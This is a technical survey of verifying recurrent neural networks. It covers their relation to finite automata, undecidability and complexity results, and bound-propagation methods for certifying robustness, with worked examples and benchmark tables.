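# Verification of recurrent neural networks and the goal of explainability by design

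## Recurrent networks, finite automata and what a proof must cover

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The hidden state is the network's only memory of earlier items. Engineers have used RNNs for speech recognition, translation, forecasting and control. Transformers, which process all the positions of a text together, have displaced them in most language work, but RNNs remain common where data arrive as a stream or where a machine must act on earlier inputs. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) describes them as widely used for agents that learn by trial and error and observe only part of their surroundings.

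Verifying a recurrent network means proving that it meets a stated requirement on every input in a stated set. This is harder than for a network that takes one input of fixed size, because sequences have no fixed length and the hidden state ranges over a continuum of values. One line of research tries to avoid both difficulties by replacing the network with a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that a computer can check exhaustively. The replacement works best if the network's hidden states fall into a small number of groups, so some researchers train or build networks to form such groups. This is one form of explainability by design, which aims to make models whose working parts people can read, instead of explaining an opaque model afterwards.

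### The network as a pair of functions

Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures*, treat an RNN as a pair of functions (r, o), and the notation is convenient. The function r computes the next hidden state from the last one and the current input, and o computes the output from the hidden state:

h(t) = r(h(t−1), x(t)),  y(t) = o(h(t)).

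These two functions and a starting vector h(0) determine what the network does on every sequence. The network classifies a word of n symbols by applying r once for each symbol and then applying o. If the possible outputs are "accept" and "reject", the set of accepted words is the network's language. Because r works on numbers, each symbol is encoded as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position reserved for that symbol and 0 elsewhere.

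The simplest common choice of r is the network that Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1990:

h(t) = tanh(U h(t−1) + V x(t) + b).

Training sets the matrices U and V and the vector b, which then stay the same at every step. The function tanh maps each component to a value between −1 and 1. Some versions use ReLU instead, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the hidden state has no upper limit. For a yes-or-no task, o is usually a weighted sum of the components of h(t), which the network compares with a threshold.

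Elman networks have trouble learning from events far back in a sequence, because the training signal tends to shrink as it passes back through many steps. The long short-term memory network (LSTM, 1997) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU, 2014) address this with gates. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current input and the previous hidden state, that multiplies another vector component by component to control how much of it passes through. An LSTM has a second vector, the cell state, which it updates by addition. One gate sets how much of the old cell state to keep, another how much new content to add, and a third how much of the result to show in h(t). A GRU has no cell state and uses its gates to mix the old hidden state with a newly computed candidate. The (r, o) view still fits an LSTM if "hidden state" means both vectors joined end to end, as it does for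 Muškardin and colleagues. Because the cell state is additive, an LSTM can use it as a counter. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) summarises experiments in which simple RNNs and GRUs failed to count.

### Automata and the languages they recognise

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has the same structure as an RNN, except that its states come from a finite set instead of a continuum. It consists of an alphabet Σ, a finite set of states Q, a start state q₀, a transition function δ that gives the next state for each state and symbol, and a set F of accepting states. The automaton accepts a word if reading it from q₀ ends in a state of F. So δ corresponds to r, and testing whether a state is in F corresponds to o. Conversely, Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, suggests viewing an RNN as an automaton with infinitely many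 states. In the 1950s, Kleene and Minsky studied automata partly as a model of the neural networks of their day.

One example is the language whose words are the empty word, 10, 1010, 101010 and so on. Its automaton starts in an accepting state. From there, a 1 takes it to a waiting state, which rejects, and a 0 then takes it back to the start. A 0 in the starting state or a 1 in the waiting state sends it to a dead state, which rejects and has no way out. The word 101 ends in the waiting state and 100 in the dead state, so the automaton rejects both.

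A DFA either accepts or rejects each input string. In a Moore machine, each state has an output from a finite set, so a DFA is a Moore machine with two outputs. In a Mealy machine, each transition has an output, so the output depends on both the state and the symbol just read.

A regular language is a set of words that some DFA recognises exactly. These are the languages that can be recognised with a fixed amount of memory, however long the word. The language of correctly nested brackets is not regular, because recognising it requires remembering how many brackets are open, and that number has no limit. A pushdown automaton can recognise it because it adds a stack, a memory in which symbols are added and removed only at the top. Pushdown automata recognise exactly the context-free languages. A deterministic pushdown automaton has at most one possible move for any combination of current state,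 next symbol and top of the stack. Such automata recognise only some of the context-free languages, including the nested brackets.

Experiments on RNNs and automata need languages whose correct automaton is already known. The usual choice is the seven regular languages that Masaru Tomita proposed in 1982. The table below lists them over the symbols 0 and 1, as *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives them, and adds a last column with the size of the smallest automaton for each, including any dead state.

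| No. | Words in the language | States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 2 |
| 2 | 10 repeated any number of times | 3 |
| 3 | every odd run of 1s has an even run of 0s after it | 5 |
| 4 | no 000 anywhere | 4 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
| 6 | number of 0s minus number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | some 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any run may be empty) | 5 |

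Definitions vary slightly between papers, and Merrill and Tsilivis use the letters a and b. The automata are tiny, but the languages differ considerably in difficulty. Very few words belong to languages 1, 2 and 7. In language 5, changing any one symbol of an accepted word produces a word the network must reject.

### Testing and proof

Merrill and Tsilivis trained Elman networks on all seven languages, using 100,000 words of length 100 for each, and every network reached 100 per cent accuracy on a held-out set of longer words. These tests are strong evidence but not proof, because there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ binary words of length 100 and nobody has run a network on more than a tiny fraction of them.

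Random testing can at least give a statistical guarantee. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, draw random words and look for one that the network accepts but the specification does not allow. If about 26,500 draws contain no such word, then with 99 per cent confidence such errors make up less than 1 per cent of the sampler's output. This guarantee says little about long words, because the sampler stops with a fixed probability before each new letter. If that probability is 10 per cent, the average word has nine letters, and fewer than one word in a billion has 200 or more. A network could therefore wrongly accept every word that long and still pass.

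A proof must cover every input in the stated set, and the method depends on whether those inputs have a maximum length. With two symbols and a maximum length of 20, there are about two million words, and a laptop can run the network on all of them. Real-valued inputs cannot all be listed, even at length one, but if the length is fixed at T, joining T copies of r end to end gives an ordinary feed-forward network, for which verification tools already exist. Marzari and Marchesini note that the computation needed for this unrolling grows exponentially with T. If the requirement covers words of all lengths, no number of copies is enough. The proof then needs an invariant, a fact about the hidden state that holds at the start and that every application of r preserves. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) uses invariants to turn questions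 about recurrent networks into simpler questions about non-recurrent ones.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) considers a verifier that may answer "true", "false" or "unknown". The verifier is sound if the requirement holds whenever it answers "true", and complete if it answers "true" whenever the requirement holds. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and testing, which searches for errors and answers "true" when it finds none, is complete.

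Practical verifiers for RNNs mostly keep soundness and give up completeness. They compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every hidden state the network can reach and possibly others, and check the requirement on that set. If the requirement holds there, it also holds for the network, but a failure may come from a hidden state that never occurs. In a worked example from *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026), the first round of bounds allows the correct class to score as low as 0.18 and a rival as high as 0.21, so the verifier cannot certify the input. A finer analysis certifies the same input, which shows that the first attempt failed because its bounds were too loose.

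Soundness also depends on whether the proof describes the network as it actually runs. Verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, but computers round. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ equals 0 when evaluated from left to right, because 2⁵³ + 1 is rounded down to 2⁵³, but equals 1 if the subtraction is done first. Szász and colleagues used such differences to build networks that behave well in theory but badly on particular hardware or software, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks.

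### What one might ask of a network

Most requirements have the form "if the input lies in one set, the output lies in another", which *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives for neural networks in general. Three kinds of requirement appear repeatedly in the literature on recurrent networks.

Robustness to small input changes is the most studied requirement. It holds for a correctly classified sequence if shifting its items by at most ε each, in any combination, never changes the predicted class. One of Lin and Hong's test sets consists of handwritten digits recorded as pen strokes, so a proof there shows that a slight shake of the hand cannot make the network classify a given 7 as a 1. The requirement is bounded because the original sequence has a fixed length.

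A safety rule need not have a time limit. A robot that steers by an RNN should never choose a move into an obstacle in front of it, whatever it has seen before. Marzari and Marchesini fix what the robot sees now and ask whether the RNN's memory can reach any hidden state that would make the robot choose the forbidden move. Other rules involve a delay. In Bollig's example, whenever some quantity reaches a critical threshold, it must drop back below it soon afterwards.

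The third kind requires the network to agree with a reference automaton A. This can mean that the network and A accept exactly the same words, which is a natural requirement for the Tomita languages. Khmelnitsky and colleagues prefer a weaker requirement, that A accepts every word the network accepts, because the task itself may not be regular. Their example is a network that recognises valid XML, a markup language whose tags open and close like brackets. No DFA can recognise exactly the valid XML documents, but for a fixed list of tags a DFA can check that every opening tag has a matching closing tag somewhere after it. A network violates the requirement if it accepts a document in which an "author" tag opens and never closes. Temporal rules over a finite alphabet can often be compiled into automata too, so the third kind covers a good part of the second.

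### A network with one unit

A very small network is enough to show the whole problem. It has one hidden unit and reads words over {0, 1}:

h(t) = tanh(3h(t−1) + 6x(t)),  h(0) = −1,

and it accepts when h is positive. In the notation above, r(h, x) = tanh(3h + 6x), and o(h) is "accept" if h > 0 and "reject" otherwise. The network should accept exactly the words that contain a 1. Here is its run on 0010, rounded to four decimals.

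| Step | Symbol | 3h(t−1) + 6x(t) | h(t) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | | −1.0000 | reject |
| 1 | 0 | −3.0000 | −0.9951 | reject |
| 2 | 0 | −2.9852 | −0.9949 | reject |
| 3 | 1 | 3.0153 | 0.9952 | accept |
| 4 | 0 | 2.9856 | 0.9949 | accept |

The 1 at step 3 moves the hidden state from one end of its range to the other, and the 0 at step 4 leaves it there. The network therefore correctly accepts 0010.

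The automaton for the same language has two states. It stays in the start state, which rejects, until it reads a 1. It then moves to the second state, which accepts, and stays there whatever it reads next.

The automaton's two states correspond only approximately to "h near −1" and "h near 1". The automaton is in the same state after each of the two opening 0s, but h is −0.9951 after the first and −0.9949, slightly closer to zero, after the second. Four steps cannot rule out that a thousand 0s would carry h across the threshold, or that some mixture of symbols would bring it back down after a 1. Longer runs cannot rule this out either, since there is always a longer word, and no general algorithm can settle such questions for every recurrent network. Proving that this network gives the right answer on every word therefore requires more than test runs.

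## What can and cannot be decided about a recurrent network

No general algorithm exists because a recurrent network, taken as an exact mathematical object, can run any computer program. *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) proved this for networks with rational weights, using Turing machines. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a finite-state control unit that reads and writes symbols on a tape of unlimited length. For every Turing machine there is a network that simulates it, and one network of about 1,000 units can run every program if it receives the program as data. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) cites a 1995 version of the proof that needs 886 units and one network step for each step of the machine.

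Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every machine and every input, whether the machine ever halts. If answering a question about networks would reveal whether a simulated machine halts, that question is also undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

### How a stack fits into one number

The tape is unlimited and the number of units is fixed, so the proof has to store the tape in the digits of the hidden state. Two stacks can replace the tape, one holding everything to the left of the machine's current position and the other everything to the right. The machine moves along the tape by taking a symbol off one stack and putting a symbol on the other.

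Siegelmann and Sontag's units use the saturated linear function σ, which turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1, and leaves everything in between unchanged. As Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) explain in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, one such unit can hold a whole stack of 0s and 1s as a number in base 4. In a convenient version of the code, the digit 1 stands for the symbol 0, the digit 3 stands for the symbol 1, and the top of the stack comes directly after the point. A stack with 1 on top, 0 below it and 1 at the bottom becomes

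s = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375,

and an empty stack is 0. The stack operations then turn into simple arithmetic.

| Operation | Formula | Result for s = 0.859375 |
|---|---|---|
| test whether the stack holds anything | σ(4s) | 1 (yes) |
| read the top symbol a | σ(4s − 2) | 1 |
| remove the top symbol a | 4s − (2a + 1) | 0.4375, or 1/4 + 3/16 |
| put a symbol b on top | (s + 2b + 1)/4 | 0.46484375 for b = 0 |

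Each formula is a weighted sum, in two cases followed by σ, which is what a unit computes. The encoding uses base 4 because it leaves a gap between stacks with 0 on top, which lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and stacks with 1 on top, which lie between 3/4 and 1. The sloping part of σ(4s − 2) falls in this gap. In base 2, 0.0111…1 and 0.1000…0 can be arbitrarily close, so no function with a fixed slope could distinguish them.

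A few more units, each with value 0 or 1, hold the state of the control. A large negative term in the weighted sum keeps a unit at 0 when its operation is not needed in the current state. The construction also works with ReLU in place of σ. Chen and colleagues replace each σ unit with two ReLU units, since σ(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

### From halting to undecidable requirements

In these constructions one unit stays at 0 while the simulated machine runs and becomes 1 when it halts. Suppose the output function o accepts when that unit is above 1/2, and the alphabet has a single letter, a, which only advances the network by one step. The network then accepts the word of T letters if the machine halts after T steps, and it accepts no words if the machine never halts. An algorithm for the emptiness problem, which asks whether a network accepts at least one word, would therefore solve the halting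 problem.

A network's language is empty exactly when the network is equivalent to a DFA that rejects every word. Because emptiness is undecidable here, no algorithm can decide, for all such networks and all DFAs, whether the two accept the same words. Khmelnitsky and colleagues prefer a weaker requirement, that the DFA accepts every word the network accepts, but this is undecidable for the same reason.

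Bollig proves emptiness undecidable by a different route, in which the letters carry information. He starts from Post's correspondence problem, which involves a finite set of tiles, each with one binary word on top and another on the bottom. The problem is to decide whether some row of these tiles, possibly with repeats, spells the same word on top and bottom. No algorithm solves this for every set of tiles. The network reads a row of tiles, one per letter, and stores the top word as a number x₁ and the bottom word as a number x₂. To append a bit u to a word, it replaces x with (x + u)/2, which puts the new bit directly after the binary point. To compare the words, Bollig forms p = (x₁ + 1 − x₂)/2, which is 1/2 exactly when they match. The product p(1 − p) reaches 1/4 only at p = 1/2, so an ordinary threshold test can detect a match. In the full proof, these numbers are acceptance probabilities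 of an automaton with random transitions, and a ReLU network stores them exactly in its hidden state.

Chen and colleagues, and later Marzouk and de la Higuera, study networks used as language models. After each symbol, such a network assigns a probability to every possible next symbol, including an end marker. A word's weight is the product of the probabilities of its symbols and the end marker. Marzouk and de la Higuera compare these networks with a probabilistic DFA, which attaches probabilities to the transitions of a DFA and so also gives every word a weight. Their proof needs only an automaton with one state and one letter, in which a word of n letters has weight 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. They build a network that simulates a machine and gives "continue" and "stop" equal probability until the machine halts, so the network gives every word the same weight as the automaton does only if the machine runs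 for ever.

The table lists the main results. All of them assume a single hidden layer, rational weights and exact arithmetic.

| Proved by | Network | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bollig | ReLU hidden units, yes-or-no output | Does it accept any word? | undecidable |
| Bollig | hidden units that are only ever 0 or 1 | Does it accept any word? | decidable |
| Chen and colleagues | ReLU language model | Do the weights of all words add up to 1? | undecidable |
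| Chen and colleagues | ReLU language model | Does any word weigh more than c? | undecidable |
| Chen and colleagues | the same, with weights that add up to 1 | Does any word weigh more than c? | decidable |
| Chen and colleagues | two ReLU language models | Do they give every word the same weight? | undecidable |
| Marzouk and de la Higuera | ReLU language model | Does it agree with a given probabilistic DFA? | undecidable |

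In the decidable case for language models, a simple algorithm lists words one by one and adds up their weights until the total passes 1 − c, after which no remaining word can weigh more than c. The algorithm always halts, but Chen and colleagues prove that no computable function of the network's size bounds the length of the heaviest word, so nobody can say in advance how long it will run.

Marzouk and de la Higuera list as open whether an algorithm can decide if the words of weight at least c are exactly the words that a given ordinary DFA accepts. The work of Chen and colleagues seems to show that no algorithm can do this for arbitrary ReLU language models. If the DFA rejects everything, the question becomes whether any word weighs at least c. In their construction, either every word weighs less than 0.12 or some word weighs at least 0.25, depending on whether a machine halts, so the question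 is undecidable for c = 0.2. Their paper leaves open whether equivalence stays undecidable with tanh or sigmoid hidden units, which are more common in trained RNNs, though it cites a proof that sigmoid networks can simulate Turing machines.

These theorems rule out a method that works for every network in a class. It may still be possible to prove a particular network correct, and the proof for the one-unit network in the previous section is short. If a network accepts a forbidden word, running it on all words in order of length will eventually find one. But there is no general method for showing that a network accepts no forbidden words.

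### Finite precision

All of this depends on numbers with unlimited digits. The base-4 code uses two bits per symbol, and a standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits, so the stack holds 12 symbols before rounding destroys the bottom ones. Double precision raises that limit to about 26. Noise in the hidden state damages the code in a similar way, as a later section explains. In *Analog computation via neural networks*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1994) went further with the idealisation by allowing weights to be arbitrary real numbers, with infinitely many digits, and obtained networks more powerful than Turing machines.

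A real network with 100 units of 32 bits each has 3,200 bits of memory, so it has at most 2³²⁰⁰ hidden states, or about 10⁹⁶³. If its inputs come from a finite alphabet, it is a finite automaton, and every question above becomes decidable. If it accepts any word, it accepts one shorter than 2³²⁰⁰ symbols, because an accepted word of that length or more must pass through some hidden state twice, and cutting out the part in between leaves a shorter accepted word. The same reasoning applies to checking equivalence with a DFA of k states, where the limit is k × 2³²⁰⁰. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, notes that checking two DFAs for equivalence takes polynomial time, but that time is polynomial in the number of states, which can reach 2³²⁰⁰ here, so the result does not make the check practical.

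Enumeration works for the smallest networks. The one-unit network has at most 2³² hidden states in 32-bit arithmetic, about 4.3 billion, and a laptop can check them all. With two units there are 2⁶⁴, and a program checking a billion per second would need about 585 years. A network may reach only a tiny fraction of its possible hidden states, but finding out how many it reaches is a hard problem, which the next section covers.

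So for a network on a real computer, the obstacle is, strictly speaking, the number of states rather than undecidability. The theorems still matter in practice because they show that a proof method that ignores rounding and covers inputs of every length must sometimes fail to give an answer. A method that relies on the number of states being finite has to handle hidden states in sets rather than one at a time. The finite automaton also depends on how the computer rounds, so the same weights can produce a different automaton on different hardware.

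### Counting, and what the architectures can remember

Some kinds of memory need far fewer bits than others. A stack needs bits in proportion to the number of symbols on it, whereas a counter needs only enough bits to write down the count. The 24 significant bits that hold a stack of 12 symbols can also count in ones up to 16,777,216, at which point adding 1 no longer changes the number. On words of ordinary length, a counter with this limit works as well as an unlimited one.

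Architectures differ in whether they can use their bits this way. Marzouk and de la Higuera report that Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav showed in 2018 that LSTMs of finite precision can simulate counter machines, which are finite automata with added counters, while simple Elman networks and GRUs cannot. An LSTM can add 1 to its cell state for each opening bracket and subtract 1 for each closing one if the gates on the old and new content are both fully open. Rounding helps keep the count exact, because a gate with an input of 20 rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. In exact arithmetic, a gate is always slightly below 1, so the count loses a little at every step.

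A GRU can keep all of its old hidden state only by taking none of the new candidate, so it cannot add a fixed amount at each step. An Elman network with tanh squeezes its whole hidden state between −1 and 1 at every step. With ReLU instead, it can count, since h(t) = ReLU(h(t−1) + 1) is a counter. Marzouk and de la Higuera credit Weiss and her co-authors with that result too.

They also cite a 2019 proof by Samuel Korsky and Robert Berwick that ReLU networks of finite precision are equivalent to finite automata. This result and the claim that ReLU networks can count appear contradictory, but they probably differ only in what they treat as finite. A network whose counter has a fixed number of bits can count only up to a limit, so it is a finite automaton, whereas a network whose counter can grow as large as the word requires can do more.

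These results show what a network could represent, which may be more than a trained network has learned. For example, an LSTM trained on a regular language may never count anything. If it does count, an automaton that copies it exactly needs at least one state for every value the counter can take, so the automaton cannot be small.

### Words of bounded length

With a maximum length T, unrolling gives a feed-forward network that computes

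y = o(r(… r(r(h(0), x(1)), x(2)) …, x(T))).

An input that arrives at step t has to pass unchanged through the layers for the earlier steps. Two ReLU units can carry each component through a layer, since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Apart from these extra units, a network with n hidden units becomes a feed-forward network with n × T units.

For ReLU units, an algorithm can always correctly decide whether some input meets given linear conditions on inputs and outputs. It tries every combination of active units, which pass on their weighted sum, and inactive units, which output 0. Fixing a combination makes the whole network linear, so linear programming can quickly find an input that meets the conditions or show that none exists for that combination. A network of n units run for T steps has 2ⁿᵀ combinations, so doubling the number of steps squares the count. For 100 units and 20 steps, there are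 2²⁰⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁶⁰².

Bollig shows that a much better method is unlikely. The reachability question, whether some allowed input leads to a forbidden output, is NP-complete for feed-forward ReLU networks. A suggested solution is easy to check, but all known algorithms need exponential time in the worst case. The proof turns logical formulas into networks. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input, and a clause such as "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" becomes

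1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃),

which is 0 if all three inputs are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1. For a negated variable, 1 − x takes the place of x. The output adds up the clauses, so a formula with k clauses has a solution exactly when the output can reach k. Since real-valued inputs could also take values such as 0.3, further units compute ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5, which is 0 only if x is 0 or 1, and the output condition requires all of these to be 0.

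This construction needs only one layer of ReLU units followed by weighted sums. A recurrent network that reads a single real-valued item has that form, with r as the ReLU layer and o as the sums, so the problem is NP-hard even for T = 1, before recurrence makes it larger.

With a finite alphabet, one can enumerate words instead of activation patterns. This is feasible for 20 binary symbols, but it does not scale either. Chen and colleagues prove that finding the heaviest word of polynomial length is NP-complete for ReLU language models whose weights add up to 1. In their proof, the letters of the word serve as the variables. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that deciding whether a ReLU language model agrees with a probabilistic DFA up to length m is EXP-hard, so it provably takes exponential time in the worst case. They write m in binary, so a length bound of a trillion adds only 40 bits to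 the input size, whereas the NP results assume that the number of steps is itself moderate.

They also prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network and a probabilistic automaton differ by more than c on some word of bounded length, even when the network's weights fit into two bits. The difficulty comes entirely from the automaton, which can read the same word along many paths at once. The network in the proof has no memory, and finding the most probable word of such an automaton is NP-hard even without a network. We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about comparing a trained network with an ordinary DFA, which has only one path for each word.

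NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and a particular proof can be far easier. If the allowed inputs lie close together, simple bounds often show that most units are always active or always inactive for those inputs. If only 30 of the 2,000 units in the example remain undetermined, about a billion cases are left, and a solver can usually rule out many of them at once.

For tanh and sigmoid units, even the bounded problem has no known general exact method. Bollig shows that deciding his full specification language, which includes these functions and a logarithmic variant of ReLU, is as hard as deciding statements about real numbers that involve addition, multiplication and the exponential function. No one knows whether any algorithm can decide all such statements, a problem that goes back to Alfred Tarski. LSTMs and GRUs use these functions and also multiply vectors, so verifiers for them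 usually replace the curves with straight-line bounds and therefore sometimes return "unknown".

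## Proving properties of the network directly

A verifier can work on the network itself by tracking a set of possible hidden states. For example, a network has one unit, h(t) = ReLU(h(t−1) + x(t)), with h(0) = 0. Its first input can be anywhere between 0 and 2, and its second anywhere between 1 and 3. Then h lies between 0 and 2 after the first step and between 1 and 5 after the second. If the requirement is a positive output after two steps, the lower bound of 1 proves it for all of the infinitely many input sequences in these ranges. Marzari and Marchesini use this example to introduce interval propagation, the simplest form of reachability analysis, which computes sets that contain every state a system can reach.

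Intervals are quick to compute, but they don't capture relations between units. If two units copy the same input between −1 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic only shows that it is between −2 and 2. Most verifiers for recurrent networks therefore keep linear formulas as well as intervals.

### Straight lines in place of curves

The verifier first unrolls the network to the length of the input, T steps. For each unit at each step it finds an interval [l, u] for v, the weighted sum that enters the unit. If l and u have the same sign, ReLU is a straight line on the whole interval and needs no approximation. If the interval crosses zero, the verifier encloses ReLU between two parallel lines:

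u/(u−l) · v ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u/(u−l) · (v − l).

In Lin and Hong's worked example, one unit's weighted sum lies between −0.04 and 0.09. The upper and lower bounding lines both have slope 0.69 and are 0.028 apart vertically. This gap grows as the interval widens, and for an interval centred on zero it is a quarter of the interval's width. For tanh, the verifier uses different straight lines above and below the curve, which are never exact.

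The verifier then works backwards from the output. The score of a class is a weighted sum of the components of the last hidden state. For an upper bound, the verifier replaces each component with its upper line if the weight is positive and with its lower line if the weight is negative. This leaves a weighted sum of the previous hidden state and the last input. The verifier repeats the replacement, and after T rounds only the inputs remain. If every input component may shift by up to ε, the largest value of this formula is its value on the original sequence plus ε times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. For a lower bound, the verifier swaps the upper and lower lines and subtracts the ε term instead of adding it. The verifier certifies the input if the lower bound for the correct class exceeds the upper bound for every other class.

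Exact verifiers also unroll the network, but they represent every ReLU exactly and search the combinations of active and inactive units with a solver for mixed-integer linear programs (MILP). These are linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Jacoby and colleagues tried RNSVerify, an unrolling tool from 2019, on a small speaker-recognition network. After 24 hours, it had not finished a query over 180 steps.

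### One interval over two groups of states

A set can contain every state the network can reach and still be too large to prove the property. The one-unit network from the first section, h(t) = tanh(3h(t−1) + 6x(t)) with h(0) = −1, should accept exactly the words that contain a 1. Suppose a verifier has to show this for the two-symbol words 01, 10 and 11. After the first symbol, h is either −0.9951 or 0.9951, so the smallest interval containing both values is [−0.9951, 0.9951]. Using this interval discards the fact that a 1 must follow an opening 0. Reading a 0 from the lower end gives −0.9949, which the network rejects, so the verifier returns "unknown" even though the network accepts all three words.

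To cover words of every length, the verifier can repeat the step, enlarging the interval each time to include the new values, until the interval stops growing. In this example, it stops at [−1, 1]. If the next symbol is a 1, the weighted sum is at least 3 × (−1) + 6 = 3, so h is at least 0.9951. This proves that the network accepts every word ending in 1. For words ending in 0, the new interval runs from −0.9951 to 0.9951, which doesn't settle whether the network accepts them. Tighter lines around tanh cannot help, because the interval joins two groups of hidden states that the network keeps apart. The next section shows that two separate intervals are enough.

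### Why bounds loosen from step to step

The verifier cannot distinguish gaps introduced by its own lines from real uncertainty about the hidden state. It passes both to the next step, where the recurrent weights may enlarge them. In the one-unit network, a small error in h grows at each step by a factor of about 3(1 − h²), where h is the new hidden state. This factor is 0.03 near h = 0.995, so errors almost vanish there, but it is 3 near h = 0. If the verifier's bounds on h are −0.01 and 0.01 and the network then reads 0s, the interval grows to ±0.99 in six steps.

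In a larger network, wider intervals also make the ranges of more weighted sums include zero, and each of these adds a new approximation gap. An early error therefore usually loosens the final bounds more than a late one. A safe input may still fail verification simply because the sequence is long.

LSTMs add another difficulty. They compute

c(t) = f ⊙ c(t−1) + i ⊙ c̃(t),  h(t) = o ⊙ tanh(c(t)),

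where f, i and o are gates, c̃(t) is the new content and ⊙ multiplies component by component. In each of the three products both factors are uncertain. The product of two variables forms a curved surface, so the verifier needs a plane above it and a plane below it instead of two lines.

Even the best planes can be loose. For a gate value g between 0 and 1 and a content value y between −1 and 1, the product is 0 at the centre of the rectangle, where g = 0.5 and y = 0. A plane's height at the centre is the average of its heights at two opposite corners. An upper plane must reach at least 1 at the corner g = 1, y = 1 and at least 0 at the opposite corner, so it lies at least 0.5 above the surface at the centre. By the same argument, a lower plane lies at least 0.5 below it. The planes therefore allow every value from −0.5 to 0.5 at the centre, which is half of the product's full range of −1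 to 1. The cell state then accumulates these errors, because a forget gate f near 1 keeps almost all of the old error while the second product adds a new one.

### From POPQORN to truncated prisms

Since 2019, research on certifying recurrent networks has largely aimed to find tighter bounding lines and planes. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces this development. POPQORN (Ko and colleagues, 2019) was the first method to carry linear bounds back through a recurrent network, but it could handle only a limited number of units and its bounds were often loose. Cert-RNN (Du and colleagues, 2021) used tangents to bound tanh and the sigmoid more closely and treated products case by case. Prover (Ryou and colleagues, 2021) used linear programming to choose each plane, minimising its total distance from points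 sampled on the surface. A plane that clears every sampled point may still cut the surface between them, so Prover then checked for this and shifted the plane if necessary.

Lin and colleagues' tool, DeepPrism, treats the two planes as the lid and floor of a box with four upright sides, a truncated rectangular prism. Its volume is the area of the base times the distance between the planes at the centre. DeepPrism minimises a weighted sum of that distance and the tilt of the planes, measured by how far their corners lie above or below their centres. Minimising the distance is close to Prover's goal, since a plane's average distance from the surface over a rectangle depends only on its height at the centre. The tilt term is probably the main novelty. A flatter lid with the same height at the centre has a lower highest point, which gives a smaller interval for the next step.

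They compared the tool with Prover and with RNN-Guard, a 2023 method that propagates a different kind of set. The test used LSTMs that read MNIST images of handwritten digits in 4 or 7 frames, with ε = 0.012. The table shows how many of 100 images each method certified within 120 seconds.

| Frames | Units per layer | Layers | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40 | 45 | 83 |
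| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62 | 86 | 93 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 53 |

DeepPrism took 11 to 22 per cent longer than Prover on the digits, and its advantage in certification was much smaller on other data. On one set of spoken commands, it certified 46 samples to Prover's 44 at the weakest noise level, and both certified 3 at the strongest. On film reviews, it certified 84 to Prover's 77 at the smallest perturbation tested.

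DeepPrism can also divide the rectangle under the surface into parts, compute planes for each part and blend them, using gradient descent to find the best weights for the input. With four frames and two layers of 32 units, at ε = 0.020, using sixteen rectangles instead of two triangles raised the number of certified images from 18 to 64 but took about 2.7 times as long. Longer inputs were harder to certify even with the finest division. For one layer of 32 units at ε = 0.014, DeepPrism certified 72 images with 4 frames and 32 with 7.

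### Splitting one unit at one step

Lin and Hong leave the lines as they are and divide the problem into cases. In their worked example, the initial bounds guaranteed the correct class a score of only 0.18, while a rival could reach 0.21. One unit's weighted sum lies between −0.04 and 0.09 at the first of two steps, so its error affects everything afterwards. The verifier splits this interval at zero, because ReLU is exactly linear on each half, and runs the rest of the computation once for each half. The correct class now scores at least 0.23 against a rival's maximum of 0.19 in one case, and at least 0.27 against 0.17 in the other. These numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning is general. The two cases cover every possibility, so proving both proves the original claim.

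Splitting every unit whose range crosses zero would take exponential time. The method therefore ranks these units with a gradient-based version of SHAP, which estimates how much each part of a network contributes to an output. It splits only the top five, starting with the earliest time step so that early splits also tighten later bounds. For LSTMs, which use tanh and the sigmoid, the best place to split may not be zero, so the method splits each interval at the point that most reduces the area between the bounding lines.

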